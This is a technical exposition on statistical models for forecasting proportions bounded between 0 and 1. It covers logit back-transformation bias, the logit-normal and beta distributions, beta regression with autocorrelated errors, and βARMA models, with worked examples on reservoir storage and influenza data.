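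The step about averages uses Jensen's inequality. If a function f curves upwards, the mean of f(Z) is at least f(mean of Z), and the inequality is reversed if f curves downwards. The inverse logit curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. When the logit is Gaussian, the net effect is that the mean of y lies between its median and 0.5.

In the example's long-run distribution, the logit has mean 2 and variance 1. Back-transforming this mean gives 0.881. A logit one standard deviation higher gives 0.953, which is 0.072 more, while one standard deviation lower gives 0.731, which is 0.150 less. Low outcomes therefore pull the average down more than high ones raise it. Numerical integration over the whole distribution gives a mean proportion of 0.845.

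Forecasting 0.881 instead of 0.845 adds 0.036², or 0.0013, to an expected squared error of 0.0155. This raises the root mean squared error by about 4%, from 0.125 to 0.130.

### Recovering the mean

A forecaster who wants the mean can average the simulated paths at each horizon; with 10,000 paths, the sampling error in this example is about 0.001. Brunsdon and Smith call the back-transformed value the "naive" forecast and find the mean by numerical integration instead. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Vector AutoRegressive To Anything (VARTA) model* (2025) simulates the full forecast distribution and cites work from as early as 1976 on forecasting with transformations.

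There is also a quick approximation. If m is the median of y and σ² is the variance of the logit at the chosen horizon,

mean ≈ m + ½σ² m(1 − m)(1 − 2m)

The product m(1 − m)(1 − 2m) is the second derivative of the inverse logit. The R forecasting package fable applies this correction automatically when the user supplies a transformation and its inverse. In the example, the correction gives 0.841, which is slightly too low because the approximation works best when σ² is small.

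Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, derives the same expression for the bias, but states that the bias is largest near 0.5 and almost absent near the bounds. The first claim is inconsistent with the formula. The inverse logit is steepest at m = 0.5, but its second derivative is zero there, so there is no bias. The bias is largest at about 0.21 and 0.79, where it is 0.048σ². Near a bound, the bias is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the forecast. With a median of 0.01 and a logit variance of 1, the mean is 0.016, which is 60% higher than the median and enough to matter when planning hospital beds from a forecast infection share.

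The correction hardly matters for many economic series. The linear AR(1) model of US unemployment had σ = 0.0041 around a mean of 0.057, or a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the logit. The correction to the one-month forecast is then about 0.0001, a hundredth of a percentage point. Brunsdon and Smith judged the gain insignificant for their Australian data because the error variances were small. For stored energy at 0.70, with σ = 0.104, the one-month correction is larger, about 0.01, or one percentage point of capacity.

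Whether to report the median or the mean depends on how the forecast will be used. The median minimises the expected absolute error, so a forecaster judged by absolute errors should report the uncorrected 0.881 in the example. The mean is necessary when forecasts have to add up. A national rate is a weighted average of regional rates, and its mean is the same weighted average of the regional means, but medians do not generally combine in this way. Comiskey is concerned with this setting because standard methods for making regional and national forecasts agree assume that the forecasts are unbiased.

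The objection therefore applies to the naive forecast but not to the model, which implies a full distribution whose mean can be calculated. A beta model with a logit link avoids the problem one step ahead because its formula gives the mean of y directly, but the problem returns at longer horizons, where unknown future values enter the formula through their logits.

### The logit-normal distribution

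If the logit of y is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, then y has a logit-normal distribution. (From here on, m is the mean of the logit.) Its density is

f(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × 1/(y(1 − y)) × exp(−(logit(y) − m)²/(2σ²))

The factor 1/(y(1 − y)) arises because the logit stretches the scale. The likelihood of a logit model can be compared with that of a linear model only after the forecaster includes this factor for every observation.

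The median is the inverse logit of m, but the mean and variance have no closed form. The R package logitnorm (2010) computes them by numerical integration. For m = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, the median is 0.646, and the package's documentation gives a mean of 0.638 and a mode (the peak of the density) of 0.664.

Many logit-normal densities look much like beta densities, but Frederic and Lad, in *A Technical Note on the Logitnormal Distribution*, observe that they differ "especially near 0 and 1". A logit-normal density always falls to zero at both ends, because the exponential term shrinks faster than 1/(y(1 − y)) grows. A beta density can keep rising all the way to a bound. *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution* adds that no logit-normal density resembles a beta density that slopes in a single direction across the interval, which occurs when one shape parameter is at most 1 and the other is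 at least 1.

This partly supports the criticism in *A Time Series Model for Responses on the Unit Interval* (Jara, Nieto-Barajas and Quintana, 2013) that Wallis's method may not adequately represent data concentrated near the boundaries. The criticism is too broad, though. A logit-normal distribution can put nearly all its probability above 0.99 if m is large enough, but it cannot reproduce a density that is highest at the bound itself.

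Even where the shapes look alike, the tails can differ enough to affect a decision. Compare the logit-normal distribution with m = 2 and σ = 1 with a beta distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation:

| | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Standard deviation | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Mode | 0.948 | 0.971 |
| Probability below 0.50 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Probability above 0.98 | 2.9% | 8.1% |

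The two distributions give the same point forecast, but the estimated risk of a reservoir spilling is nearly three times as high under one as under the other. Neither estimate is right in general, so a forecaster would have to check which distribution fits the data better.

A logit-normal density can also have two peaks. Its peaks and troughs satisfy logit(y) = σ²(2y − 1) + m. When m = 0 and σ² exceeds 2, this equation has three solutions, which are two peaks and a dip between them at 0.5. This can happen when a forecaster differences the logits, because the variance of a random walk grows without limit. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the series starts at 0.5, the forecast distribution has two peaks from step 23 onwards. After 100 steps, about a third of the probability lies below 0.05 or above 0.95. The forecasts stay within the bounds but imply that the series will probably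 drift towards one of them, and few unemployment rates or reservoir levels do that.

Some forecasters add a third parameter to make the distribution's shape more flexible. The generalized logit-normal distribution, which the two wind-power papers use, raises the proportion to a power before taking the logit. A power of 1 gives the ordinary logit-normal distribution.

### Zeros, extreme values and log-odds

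The logit is undefined at exactly 0 or 1, so forecasters often replace zeros with a small number. The choice of number is arbitrary and can have a large effect. The logit of 0.001 is −6.9 and that of 0.0001 is −9.2, while a typical value of 0.05 has a logit of −2.9. Exact zeros and ones are also a problem for ordinary beta models, because the likelihood contains the logarithms of y and 1 − y.

Values close to a bound cause a milder form of the problem. The logit stretches the scale there, so a tiny measurement or rounding error can look like a large shock. For example, an infection share reported as 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, so its logit could be anywhere from −7.6 to −6.5. Least squares on the logits gives such errors the same weight as real movements in the middle of the range.

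Beta models share part of this weakness. When past values enter through their logits, an extreme observation has the same kind of effect on the next forecast. But the variance of the logit is constant in a logit-ARIMA model, whereas in a beta model with constant precision it is inversely proportional to μ(1 − μ), according to an approximation by Palm and colleagues. It is therefore about five times as large at a mean of 0.95 as at 0.5, so the beta model allows for more scatter in the logits near the bounds and gives that scatter less weight.

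The last objection, noted by Grillenzoni, is that the change of scale makes coefficients harder to interpret, for instance when an analyst wants to extract a trend or test whether one series causes another. In the invented model, φ_1 = 0.8 means that the log-odds, not the proportion, move a fifth of the way to their long-run value at each step. If a policy raises the logit by 0.1, the odds rise by about 10.5% whatever the starting level, but a rate of 5% rises to 5.5% while a rate of 50% rises to 52.5%. The same arithmetic applies to a beta model with a logit link, except that the odds are computed from the mean rather than from the median, as they are in a logit-ARIMA model.

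## The beta distribution and beta regression

A logit-ARIMA model produces a bounded distribution by transforming a Gaussian one. The beta distribution is already defined on the unit interval, so it can model proportions directly. Beta regression relates the mean of this distribution to other variables, and beta autoregressive models extend it to time series.

### The density, its mean and its variance

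In its usual form, the beta density has two positive shape parameters, here r and s:

f(y) = Γ(r + s)/(Γ(r)Γ(s)) × y^(r−1) × (1 − y)^(s−1), for 0 < y < 1

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. It satisfies Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), and Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for any positive whole number n. The fraction at the front makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The curve's shape depends on r near 0 and on s near 1.

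To find the mean, multiply the density by y and integrate. The extra y raises the first exponent by one, so the integral is again of the beta form, with r + 1 in place of r:

E(y) = Γ(r + s)/(Γ(r)Γ(s)) × Γ(r + 1)Γ(s)/Γ(r + s + 1) = r/(r + s)

The shape parameters are awkward for regression because a change in either one moves both the mean and the spread. Ferrari and Cribari-Neto (2004), in *Beta Regression for Modelling Rates and Proportions*, therefore described the distribution by its mean and a second parameter for its spread. With μ = r/(r + s) and precision ν = r + s, the shape parameters become r = μν and s = (1 − μ)ν, and the density is

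f(y) = Γ(ν)/(Γ(μν)Γ((1 − μ)ν)) × y^(μν−1) × (1 − y)^((1−μ)ν−1)

The variance follows from the mean of y². Multiplying the density by y² instead of y gives

E(y²) = r(r + 1)/((r + s)(r + s + 1)) = μ(μν + 1)/(1 + ν)

Subtracting μ² leaves

variance = (μ²ν + μ − μ²ν − μ²)/(1 + ν) = μ(1 − μ)/(1 + ν)

The variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + ν) is below the limit of μ(1 − μ) for any positive ν. The share of successes in n independent trials has variance μ(1 − μ)/n, so a beta distribution with precision ν = 12 has the same variance as a share from 13 trials. The standard deviation of this beta distribution is 0.139 at a mean of 0.5, 0.083 at 0.9 and 0.028 at 0.99. With a single value of ν, the distribution narrows as the mean approaches either bound, which a linear model with constant σ cannot reproduce.

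### The shapes of the density

When both shape parameters exceed 1, the density has a single peak at (μν − 1)/(ν − 2). Other values give quite different curves:

| Mean μ | Precision ν | Shape parameters | Standard deviation | Form of the density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 0.139 | Symmetric, peak at 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 10.8 and 1.2 | 0.083 | Skewed, peak at 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 11.4 and 0.6 | 0.060 | Rises without limit towards 1 |
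| 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.289 | Flat |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.354 | U-shaped, rising towards both bounds |

The density grows without bound near 1 when (1 − μ)ν is less than 1, which means μ is above 1 − 1/ν. It does the same near 0 when μ is below 1/ν. With ν = 12, this happens for means above 0.917 or below 0.083. The area under the curve stays finite, so the probability of exactly 0 or 1 is still zero.

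For many economic series the precision is so high that these shapes never appear. The linear AR(1) model of US unemployment, for example, has an error standard deviation of 0.0041 around a mean of 0.057, which corresponds to a ν of about 3,200. With that precision, the density is almost Gaussian at ordinary unemployment rates and would pile up at zero only if the expected rate fell below about 0.03%.

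For stored energy, a beta distribution with ν = 20 and a mean of 0.70 has a standard deviation of 0.10, close to the 0.104 of the linear AR(3) model. At a mean of 0.95, the shape parameters are 19 and 1, so the density is 19y^18 and the probability of a value below y is y^19. The 95% interval runs from 0.824 to 0.999, while the linear model's runs from 0.746 to 1.154. The probability of a level above 0.98 is 1 − 0.98^19, or 32%, under the beta distribution. It is 39% under the linear model, but most of that is the probability of a level above 1.

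The beta distribution has only two parameters, so its mean and variance determine its skewness and tails. Its density also cannot have two peaks inside the interval.

### Beta regression

Kieschnick and McCullough compared several regression models for proportions on two datasets. They recommended either a regression based on the beta distribution or a quasi-likelihood method that Papke and Wooldridge published in 1996, which requires a formula for the mean but not a full distribution. They preferred the beta model unless the sample was large enough to justify the large-sample theory behind quasi-likelihood. Forecasters have another reason to prefer the beta model, since prediction intervals require a distribution.

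Ferrari and Cribari-Neto gave beta regression its now standard form. The observations y_t are independent and beta distributed, with means μ_t and a common precision ν, and

g(μ_t) = α + β_1 x_{1t} + … + β_k x_{kt}

The x's are covariates, such as temperature or income, and the β's are their coefficients. The link function g is usually the logit. Software estimates the coefficients and ν by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed data most probable.

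One of the original applications modeled the share of income that 38 households spent on food. In Cribari-Neto and Zeileis's reproduction, the coefficient for household size is 0.1185 and the estimated precision is 35.6. With a logit link, one more person at the same income multiplies the odds μ/(1 − μ) by exp(0.1185), or 1.126. If the expected food share is 0.25, one more person raises the odds from 0.333 to 0.375 and the expected share to 0.273. Individual households vary around that mean with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

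The precision can also depend on covariates, usually through a linear formula for log(ν_t). This helps when the variance does not follow μ(1 − μ), as Scher found for stored energy. But a poor choice of link can also make the precision appear to change. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis illustrate this with 32 measurements of the proportion of crude oil converted to gasoline. Letting the precision of a logit model depend on temperature improved the Akaike criterion by 2.4, while keeping the precision constant and switching to the log-log link, −log(−log μ), improved it by 22.7. With that link, adding temperature to the precision formula was no longer useful. For the household data, the choice of link made little difference because fewer of the shares were extreme.

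Exact zeros and ones remain a problem. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis mention a common adjustment, which replaces every y in a sample of size n with

(y(n − 1) + 0.5)/n

This moves all values slightly towards 0.5. An exact 1 becomes 0.989 when n = 44 and 0.999 when n = 500, with logits of 4.5 and 6.9. Because the same observation becomes more extreme on the logit scale in a larger sample, the adjustment is suitable for a few boundary values but not for a series with many.

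### The logit of the mean and the mean of the logit

A linear regression of logit(y) on the covariates models the mean of logit(y), whereas beta regression models the logit of the mean of y. Ferrari and Cribari-Neto considered this an advantage of beta regression because its coefficients directly describe the expected proportion and its odds.

For a beta variable, the difference between the two quantities has an exact formula. The expected logit is

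E[logit(y)] = ψ(μν) − ψ((1 − μ)ν)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which MathWorld's *Digamma Function* defines as the derivative of log Γ. To derive the formula, start from the integral that scales the density:

∫ y^(r−1) (1 − y)^(s−1) dy = Γ(r)Γ(s)/Γ(r + s)

Differentiating the left side with respect to r multiplies the integrand by log y. Dividing both sides by the original integral then gives E[log y] = ψ(r) − ψ(r + s). In the same way, E[log(1 − y)] = ψ(s) − ψ(r + s). The logit is log y − log(1 − y), so its expected value is ψ(r) − ψ(s).

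The rule ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, from ProofWiki's *Properties of Digamma Function*, makes some cases easy to calculate by hand. For μ = 0.75 and ν = 12, the shape parameters are 9 and 3, and

ψ(9) − ψ(3) = 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 = 1.218

The logit of 0.75 is only 1.099. The gap widens as the distribution becomes more skewed:

| Mean μ (ν = 12) | logit(μ) | Expected logit | Expected logit transformed back |
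|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 1.218 | 0.772 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 2.622 | 0.932 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 3.930 | 0.981 |

When the mean is above 0.5, values very close to 1 have very large logits, which pull the average logit above the logit of the mean. Values very close to 0 pull it below in the same way when the mean is under 0.5. The gap shrinks as the precision ν rises. At a mean of 0.9, it is 0.42 with ν = 12 and 0.05 with ν = 100.

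The gap affects slopes as well as levels. If a covariate raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.9, the logit of the mean increases by 2.20 and the expected logit by 2.62. A regression on the logits would therefore give an effect about 19% larger than a beta regression fitted to the same data.

Cribari-Neto and Zeileis report both kinds of regression for the reading accuracy scores of 19 dyslexic and 25 other Australian children. For a child of average measured intelligence without dyslexia, the logit regression predicts an accuracy of 0.94 after back-transformation, while the beta regression predicts 0.87. For a dyslexic child, both predict about 0.59 or 0.60, because dyslexic children's scores are close to the middle of the range. The models also led to different conclusions about whether the relationship between intelligence and accuracy differed between the two groups, with a p-value of 0.068 in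 the logit regression and below 0.001 in the beta regression. The beta regression also allowed the precision to vary, so the distinction between the two means does not explain all of these differences.

The right approach depends on the dataset. Regression on logits is the correct model if the logits are Gaussian with constant variance, while beta regression relies on the beta distribution and the chosen link function fitting the data.

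### What goes wrong with a time series

Beta regression assumes that the observations are independent given the covariates. *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) notes that time series often violate this assumption, because neighbouring values of a rate tend to be correlated. For example, a model with only an intercept, fitted to the stored-energy series, would forecast about 0.70 for the next month whether the reservoirs were now at 0.30 or at 0.98.

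Correlated data also contain less information about the mean than the same number of independent observations. If each value has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of the sample mean is (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what it would be under independence. Two hundred monthly observations then estimate the mean about as precisely as 22 independent ones. Software that assumes independence reports a standard error only a third as large as it should be.

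Guolo and Varin (2014), in *Beta regression for time series analysis of bounded data*, measured the effect in a simulation modelled on weekly influenza data. They generated 1,000 series of 368 weeks with a trend, a yearly cycle and strongly autocorrelated errors, and used the first 364 weeks for fitting. A beta regression with the correct trend and seasonal terms, but with independent errors, estimated the coefficients of the mean with almost no bias. Its standard errors were far too small:

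| Term in the formula for the mean | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | Average reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Trend | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cosine term | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Sine term | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With errors of this size, a nominal 95% confidence interval for the intercept would contain the true value only about half the time. Even if there were no trend, a test for one at the 5% level would be significant in roughly 40% of series. This matters for interrupted time series studies, which compare a series before and after an intervention such as a new hospital policy. An ordinary fluctuation that lasts several months can look like an effect of the policy.

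The prediction intervals seem to be less affected. Four weeks ahead, the 95% intervals from the independent model covered 90.0% of outcomes, against 93.0% for a model with autocorrelated errors. One week ahead, the figures were 93.2% and 94.8%. The independent model's coverage is reasonably good because the model describes the overall spread around the seasonal pattern, and coverage averages over times when the intervals do well and times when they do badly. But the model doesn't use the current level of the series. In the simulated process, conditioning on past values reduces the standard deviation of next week's error to about 38% of its overall value, so the independent model's intervals are about two and a half times as wide as they need to be. They are also in the wrong place when the series is unusually high or low. If this week's error is two standard deviations above its mean, the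 nominal 95% interval for next week covers only about 63% of outcomes.

### What trend and seasonal terms can fix

The forecaster can add covariates that depend only on the date. A yearly cycle in weekly data needs two terms, sin(2πt/52) and cos(2πt/52), whose coefficients together set the height and timing of the peak. A time trend adds a steady rise or fall on the logit scale. These terms remove correlation caused by the calendar, such as January values being high every year. They also improve forecasts many months ahead, when the last observation has little influence and the season matters most.

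Trend and seasonal terms don't remove the correlation caused by the persistence of the series. Guolo and Varin studied Google's estimates of the percentage of Canadians with influenza-like illness, derived from web searches. They fitted their models to the weeks up to June 2010, leaving out 19 anomalous ones. Even with a trend and a yearly cycle in the model, the estimated correlation was 0.94 between errors one week apart and 0.64 between errors four weeks apart. Allowing for this correlation lowered the Akaike criterion by more than 600, a very large improvement. No function of the date can capture this persistence, because an epidemic that is worse than usual for the season this week will probably still be worse than usual next week.

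Adding a better covariate does not necessarily reduce the correlation between successive errors either. Guolo and Varin later fitted the full series to 2013 with an added term for the Christmas and New Year weeks. Its coefficient of 0.11 meant that the odds of illness were about 12% higher in those weeks, and the model fitted clearly better. But the autoregressive coefficients of the errors barely changed, from 1.52 and −0.60 to 1.57 and −0.64.

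Another weakness of fixed seasonal terms is that they put the peak in the same week every year, with the same height on the logit scale unless there is a trend. The Canadian series had epidemic peaks in December 2003, in October and November 2009, and around the turn of the year in 2012–2013. Bayer, Cintra and Cribari-Neto (2018), in *Beta seasonal autoregressive moving average models*, argue that sine and cosine terms are inappropriate when the seasonal pattern changes randomly over time.

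A trend term carries a greater risk. A persistent series often drifts in one direction for years without any lasting trend, and standard errors that are too small make the drift look significant. The forecasts then keep approaching 0 or 1, as they do with drift in a logit-ARIMA model. Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation would make the test of the trend more reliable, but they would not change the forecasts.

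The choice of model therefore depends on the serial correlation that remains after including the covariates. *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) recommends ordinary beta regression for continuous proportions with no evidence of serial dependence, and beta regression with autoregressive terms otherwise. A forecaster can model the dependence by adding past values of the series to the formula for g(μ_t), as βARMA models do, or by linking the errors through a copula, as Guolo and Varin did.

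## The beta autoregressive moving average model

The βARMA model keeps the beta distribution and link function of beta regression but drops the assumption of independent observations. The mean of each observation depends on earlier values through an ARMA-type formula.

### Origins in the generalized ARMA model

The formula is older than its use with the beta distribution. Grande and colleagues trace it to work by Zeger and Qaqish in 1988 and by Li in 1994 on regression models for non-Gaussian series. Benjamin, Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2003), in *Generalized Autoregressive Moving Average Models*, gave the approach its present name, usually shortened to GARMA. A GARMA model specifies a distribution for y_t given the past, such as a Poisson distribution for counts, and applies an ARMA structure to a function of that distribution's mean. The model is observation-driven, which means that the coefficients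 and past data determine the current mean exactly.

Benjamin and colleagues restricted the distribution to an exponential family in which the log-density contains y multiplied by a function of the mean. The beta distribution does not have this form, because the only term in its log-density that involves both y and μ is μν × logit(y), which contains the logit of y instead of y itself. Grande and colleagues therefore call such models "GARMA-like". Rocha and Cribari-Neto (2009), in *Beta autoregressive moving average models*, combined the GARMA structure with the mean-and-precision form of the beta distribution that Ferrari and Cribari-Neto had introduced in 2004.

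### The two equations

The first part of the model is the distribution. Given everything observed before t, y_t is beta distributed with mean μ_t and precision ν, so its conditional variance is μ_t(1 − μ_t)/(1 + ν). The second part is the formula for the mean:

g(μ_t) = α + φ_1 g(y_{t−1}) + … + φ_p g(y_{t−p}) + θ_1 r_{t−1} + … + θ_q r_{t−q}

where r_t = g(y_t) − g(μ_t)

This is a βARMA(p,q) model. The right-hand side of the first line is the linear predictor η_t, and μ_t is the inverse link function applied to η_t. With a logit link, the model predicts the log-odds of the mean from the log-odds of past observations and from past errors in log-odds. Maximum likelihood estimates the coefficients and ν jointly.

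Published coefficients are not always comparable, because authors write the formula differently. Bayer and colleagues subtract the moving average terms in their seasonal version, so a θ_1 of 0.36 here would be −0.36 there. Others, such as Zuniga Lastra and Alencar (2026) in *Threshold Generalized Autoregressive Moving Average Models*, subtract the intercept from each past g(y) before multiplying by φ_i, so their intercept corresponds to α/(1 − φ_1 − … − φ_p) in the notation used here.

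Covariates enter as they do in beta regression, with one adjustment. For a single covariate x_t with coefficient β,

g(μ_t) = α + βx_t + φ_1(g(y_{t−1}) − βx_{t−1}) + … + θ_1 r_{t−1} + …

The autoregressive terms apply to what remains of each past value after subtracting the covariate's effect. Suppose φ_1 = 0.5, β = 0.2, and a new policy permanently changes x from 0 to 1. Apart from random variation, the log-odds rise by 0.2 and stay there. Without the subtraction, the higher past values would add to the effect, which would grow from 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.35, and on toward 0.4. The subtraction therefore lets an analyst read β as the policy's whole effect on the log-odds.

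Rocha and Cribari-Neto allowed only non-random covariates, such as trends and seasonal terms. *Beta autoregressive fractionally integrated moving average models* (Pumi, Valk and colleagues, 2018) used a more general likelihood that also allows random covariates, such as rainfall.

### Why every value stays in the unit interval

The proof takes two steps:

1. If all past values lie in (0,1), their links are finite, so η_t is a real number and its inverse link μ_t lies in (0,1).
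2. Both shape parameters, μ_tν and (1 − μ_t)ν, are then positive, so y_t has a proper beta distribution and also lies in (0,1). The same argument applies at t + 1.

Neither step uses any condition on α, the φ's or the θ's, whereas a linear model needs one.

The model guarantees only that forecasts stay between 0 and 1, and a forecast in that range can still be implausible. With α = 0, φ_1 = 1.5 and no moving average term, a value of 0.90 gives a mean of 0.964 for the next period. If each later value equals its mean, the following means are 0.993 and 0.9994. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. In standard double precision, the inverse logit of 40 rounds to exactly 1, and the logit of 1 is undefined.

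### Residuals instead of shocks

To simulate a Gaussian ARMA model, a program draws a random shock ε_t and adds it to μ_t to obtain y_t. For a βARMA model, it calculates μ_t, draws y_t from the beta distribution and then computes the error r_t from y_t and μ_t. Scher emphasizes that the errors of a βARMA model do not drive the series as the shocks of a Gaussian ARMA model do.

Drawing y_t from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_t and standard deviation σ is the same as adding a Gaussian shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ to μ_t, whatever μ_t is. A beta variable can't be written as its mean plus a shock whose distribution is the same at every mean, because the distances from the mean to 0 and 1 change as the mean changes.

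Even so, the βARMA formula can be rewritten to look like an ordinary ARMA model. Adding r_t to both sides turns the left side into g(y_t):

g(y_t) = α + φ_1 g(y_{t−1}) + … + r_t + θ_1 r_{t−1} + …

With a logit link, this is also the equation of a logit-ARMA model. The two models differ only in the distribution of the error, which is Gaussian with mean zero and constant variance in the logit-ARMA model but depends on μ_t in the βARMA model.

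### One step with the stored-energy model

A published βARMA(1,1) fit to the stored-energy proportion in South Brazil has α = 0.3452, φ_1 = 0.5235, θ_1 = 0.3588 and ν = 11.76, with a logit link. Suppose that the model gave a mean of 0.85 for this month and that the observed value was 0.95. The residual is

r_t = logit(0.95) − logit(0.85) = 2.944 − 1.735 = 1.210

and the linear predictor for next month is

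0.3452 + 0.5235 × 2.944 + 0.3588 × 1.210 = 2.321

Next month's expected value is the inverse logit of 2.321, or 0.911. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.911 × 0.089/12.76, or 0.080.

The moving average term matters here. If the model had expected 0.95 all along, r_t would have been zero and next month's mean would have been 0.868. The same reservoir level thus leads to a higher forecast when it came as a surprise. Substituting the definition of r_t gives another way to see this:

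η_{t+1} = α + (φ_1 + θ_1) logit(y_t) − θ_1 η_t

The latest observation has a weight of 0.88 in this form, much more than φ_1 alone suggests.

Other observed values in a month with the same expected level of 0.85 would give these results:

| Observed y_t | Residual r_t | Next mean | Standard deviation | Shape parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.89 | 0.615 | 0.136 | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.116 | 9.1 and 2.6 |
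| 0.95 | 1.21 | 0.911 | 0.080 | 10.7 and 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 2.86 | 0.978 | 0.041 | 11.5 and 0.26 |

After a value of 0.95, the forecast density is strongly skewed, rising to a peak at about 0.995 and then dropping to zero at 1. The median, 0.933, is above the mean, and the reservoirs have a 61% chance of ending the next month above that mean. The level has about an 18% chance of being above 0.98 and about a 10% chance of being below 0.80. A Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 13% of its probability above 1.

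When the previous value is 0.99, the second shape parameter is below 1, so the density increases without bound as the value approaches 1, a full reservoir. With a precision of 11.76, this happens whenever the mean exceeds 1 − 1/11.76, or about 0.915.

### Errors on the original scale and on the link scale

Some βARMA models use the error on the original scale, y_t − μ_t, in the moving average terms instead of the error on the link scale. The coefficients are not interchangeable between the two versions. In the example above, the error is 0.10 on the original scale and 1.21 on the link scale, so using the original-scale error with the same θ_1 would lower next month's mean from 0.911 to 0.872.

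The original-scale error has simpler statistical properties. Its expected value given the past is exactly zero, because μ_t is the expected value of y_t given the past. The errors therefore form a martingale difference sequence. They are also uncorrelated, because the later of any two errors has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier one was, so their product averages zero.

The link-scale error has mean zero only approximately. Its expected value given the past is the same gap between the expected logit and the logit of the mean as in beta regression:

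ψ(μ_tν) − ψ((1 − μ_t)ν) − logit(μ_t)

Zheng, Xiao and Chen (2015), in *Generalized ARMA models with martingale difference errors*, also give the exact variance of the logit, which is ψ_1(μ_tν) + ψ_1((1 − μ_t)ν), where ψ_1 is the derivative of ψ. For the stored-energy precision of 11.76, these formulas give:

| Mean μ_t | Standard deviation of y_t − μ_t | Mean of r_t | Standard deviation of r_t |
|---|---|---|---|
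| 0.50 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.128 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.100 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| 0.911 | 0.080 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

As the reservoirs fill, the errors shrink on the original scale and grow on the link scale. With a logit link, the link-scale error is at least four times as large as the original-scale error, because the slope of the logit is at least 4 everywhere. This contradicts Scher's reasoning that the two errors should be about equal when the precision is high. They are roughly proportional when the precision is high and μ_t changes little.

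The nonzero mean of r_t affects the long-run level of the series. If the series settles down, taking averages on both sides of the logit equation gives

average logit = (α + (1 + θ_1) × average of r_t)/(1 − φ_1)

If r_t averages zero, the stored-energy coefficients imply an average logit of 0.72, which corresponds to a proportion of 0.67. If r_t averages 0.1 instead, the average logit rises to 1.01 and the corresponding proportion to 0.73. A forecaster who treats α/(1 − φ_1) as the average logit can therefore be off by several percentage points.

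The βARMA formula itself is exact, although Pumi and colleagues use an approximation to motivate their version of the model. They assume an ARMA-type process for g(y_t), take expected values and replace the expected g(y_t) with g(μ_t), which approximates it. The resulting formula then defines μ_t, and the mean of y_t is exactly μ_t.

Zheng and colleagues remove the approximation with a modified model. They set the expected logit of y_t, instead of the logit of its mean, equal to the linear predictor:

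ψ(μ_tν) − ψ((1 − μ_t)ν) = η_t

The link-scale errors then have a mean of exactly zero, but μ_t no longer has an explicit formula. Software has to solve for it numerically, and the solution depends on ν. For η_t = 2.321 and ν = 11.76, the modified model gives a mean of about 0.879, compared with 0.911 in the βARMA model. Forecasts from fitted models would usually differ by less, because each model would have its own coefficients.

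### The linear-link version

A simpler option is to leave out the link and make the mean a linear function of past values. Casarin, Dalla Valle and Leisen do this in *Bayesian Model Selection for Beta Autoregressive Processes*:

μ_t = α + φ_1 y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p}

y_t still has a beta distribution, but its mean stays in the unit interval only because of the restrictions on α and the φ's (all positive, with a sum below 1). If a Gaussian model forecasts 1.006, a forecaster can clip the value. But no beta distribution has a mean of 1.006, so the likelihood is undefined there and estimation fails. To avoid numerical trouble, Casarin and colleagues also use a prior distribution that favors coefficients away from the edges of the permitted region.

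These restrictions exclude many useful models, including the linear AR(3) model of stored energy, which has a negative φ_2, and models of series that tend to alternate between high and low values.

In return, the linear version is much easier to analyse. The error y_t − μ_t has mean zero given the past, so the series obeys an ordinary autoregressive equation, and plug-in forecasts of the mean are exact at every horizon. With one lag, the long-run mean is m = α/(1 − φ_1), and even the long-run variance V has a simple formula. It is the variance of μ_t, which is φ_1²V, plus the average conditional variance:

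V = φ_1²V + (m(1 − m) − φ_1²V)/(1 + ν)

Solving for V gives

V = m(1 − m)/(1 + ν(1 − φ_1²))

With m = 0.70, φ_1 = 0.8 and ν = 11.76, the standard deviation is 0.20, the same as in the stored-energy data. A βARMA model with a logit link has no comparably simple formula.

### Is a βARMA model stationary?

The βARMA equations describe one step at a time and, as Grande and colleagues note, do not impose stationarity. An ordinary ARMA model is stationary when the roots of 1 − φ_1z − … − φ_pz^p lie outside the unit circle. The stored-energy model, with φ_1 = 0.5235, meets this condition, and its logits obey an equation of ARMA form, but these facts alone do not establish that the model is stationary.

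The conclusion does not follow, because the ARMA theorem assumes stationary errors. The distribution of r_t depends on μ_t, which depends on past values of the series, so assuming that r_t is stationary would be circular.

Published results cover related models. Benjamin and colleagues' conditions apply to models without a transforming link, such as the linear version above. *Bivariate generalized autoregressive models for forecasting bivariate non-Gaussian time series* (2025) extends them to pairs of series, and requires the combined effect of the covariates to be constant over time. Woodard, Matteson and Henderson (2011), in *Stationarity of generalized autoregressive moving average models*, proved stationarity under certain conditions for GARMA models of counts and other discrete data. For GARMA models in general, Zuniga Lastra and Alencar still described the question as open in November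 2026, and assumed that the root conditions were enough.

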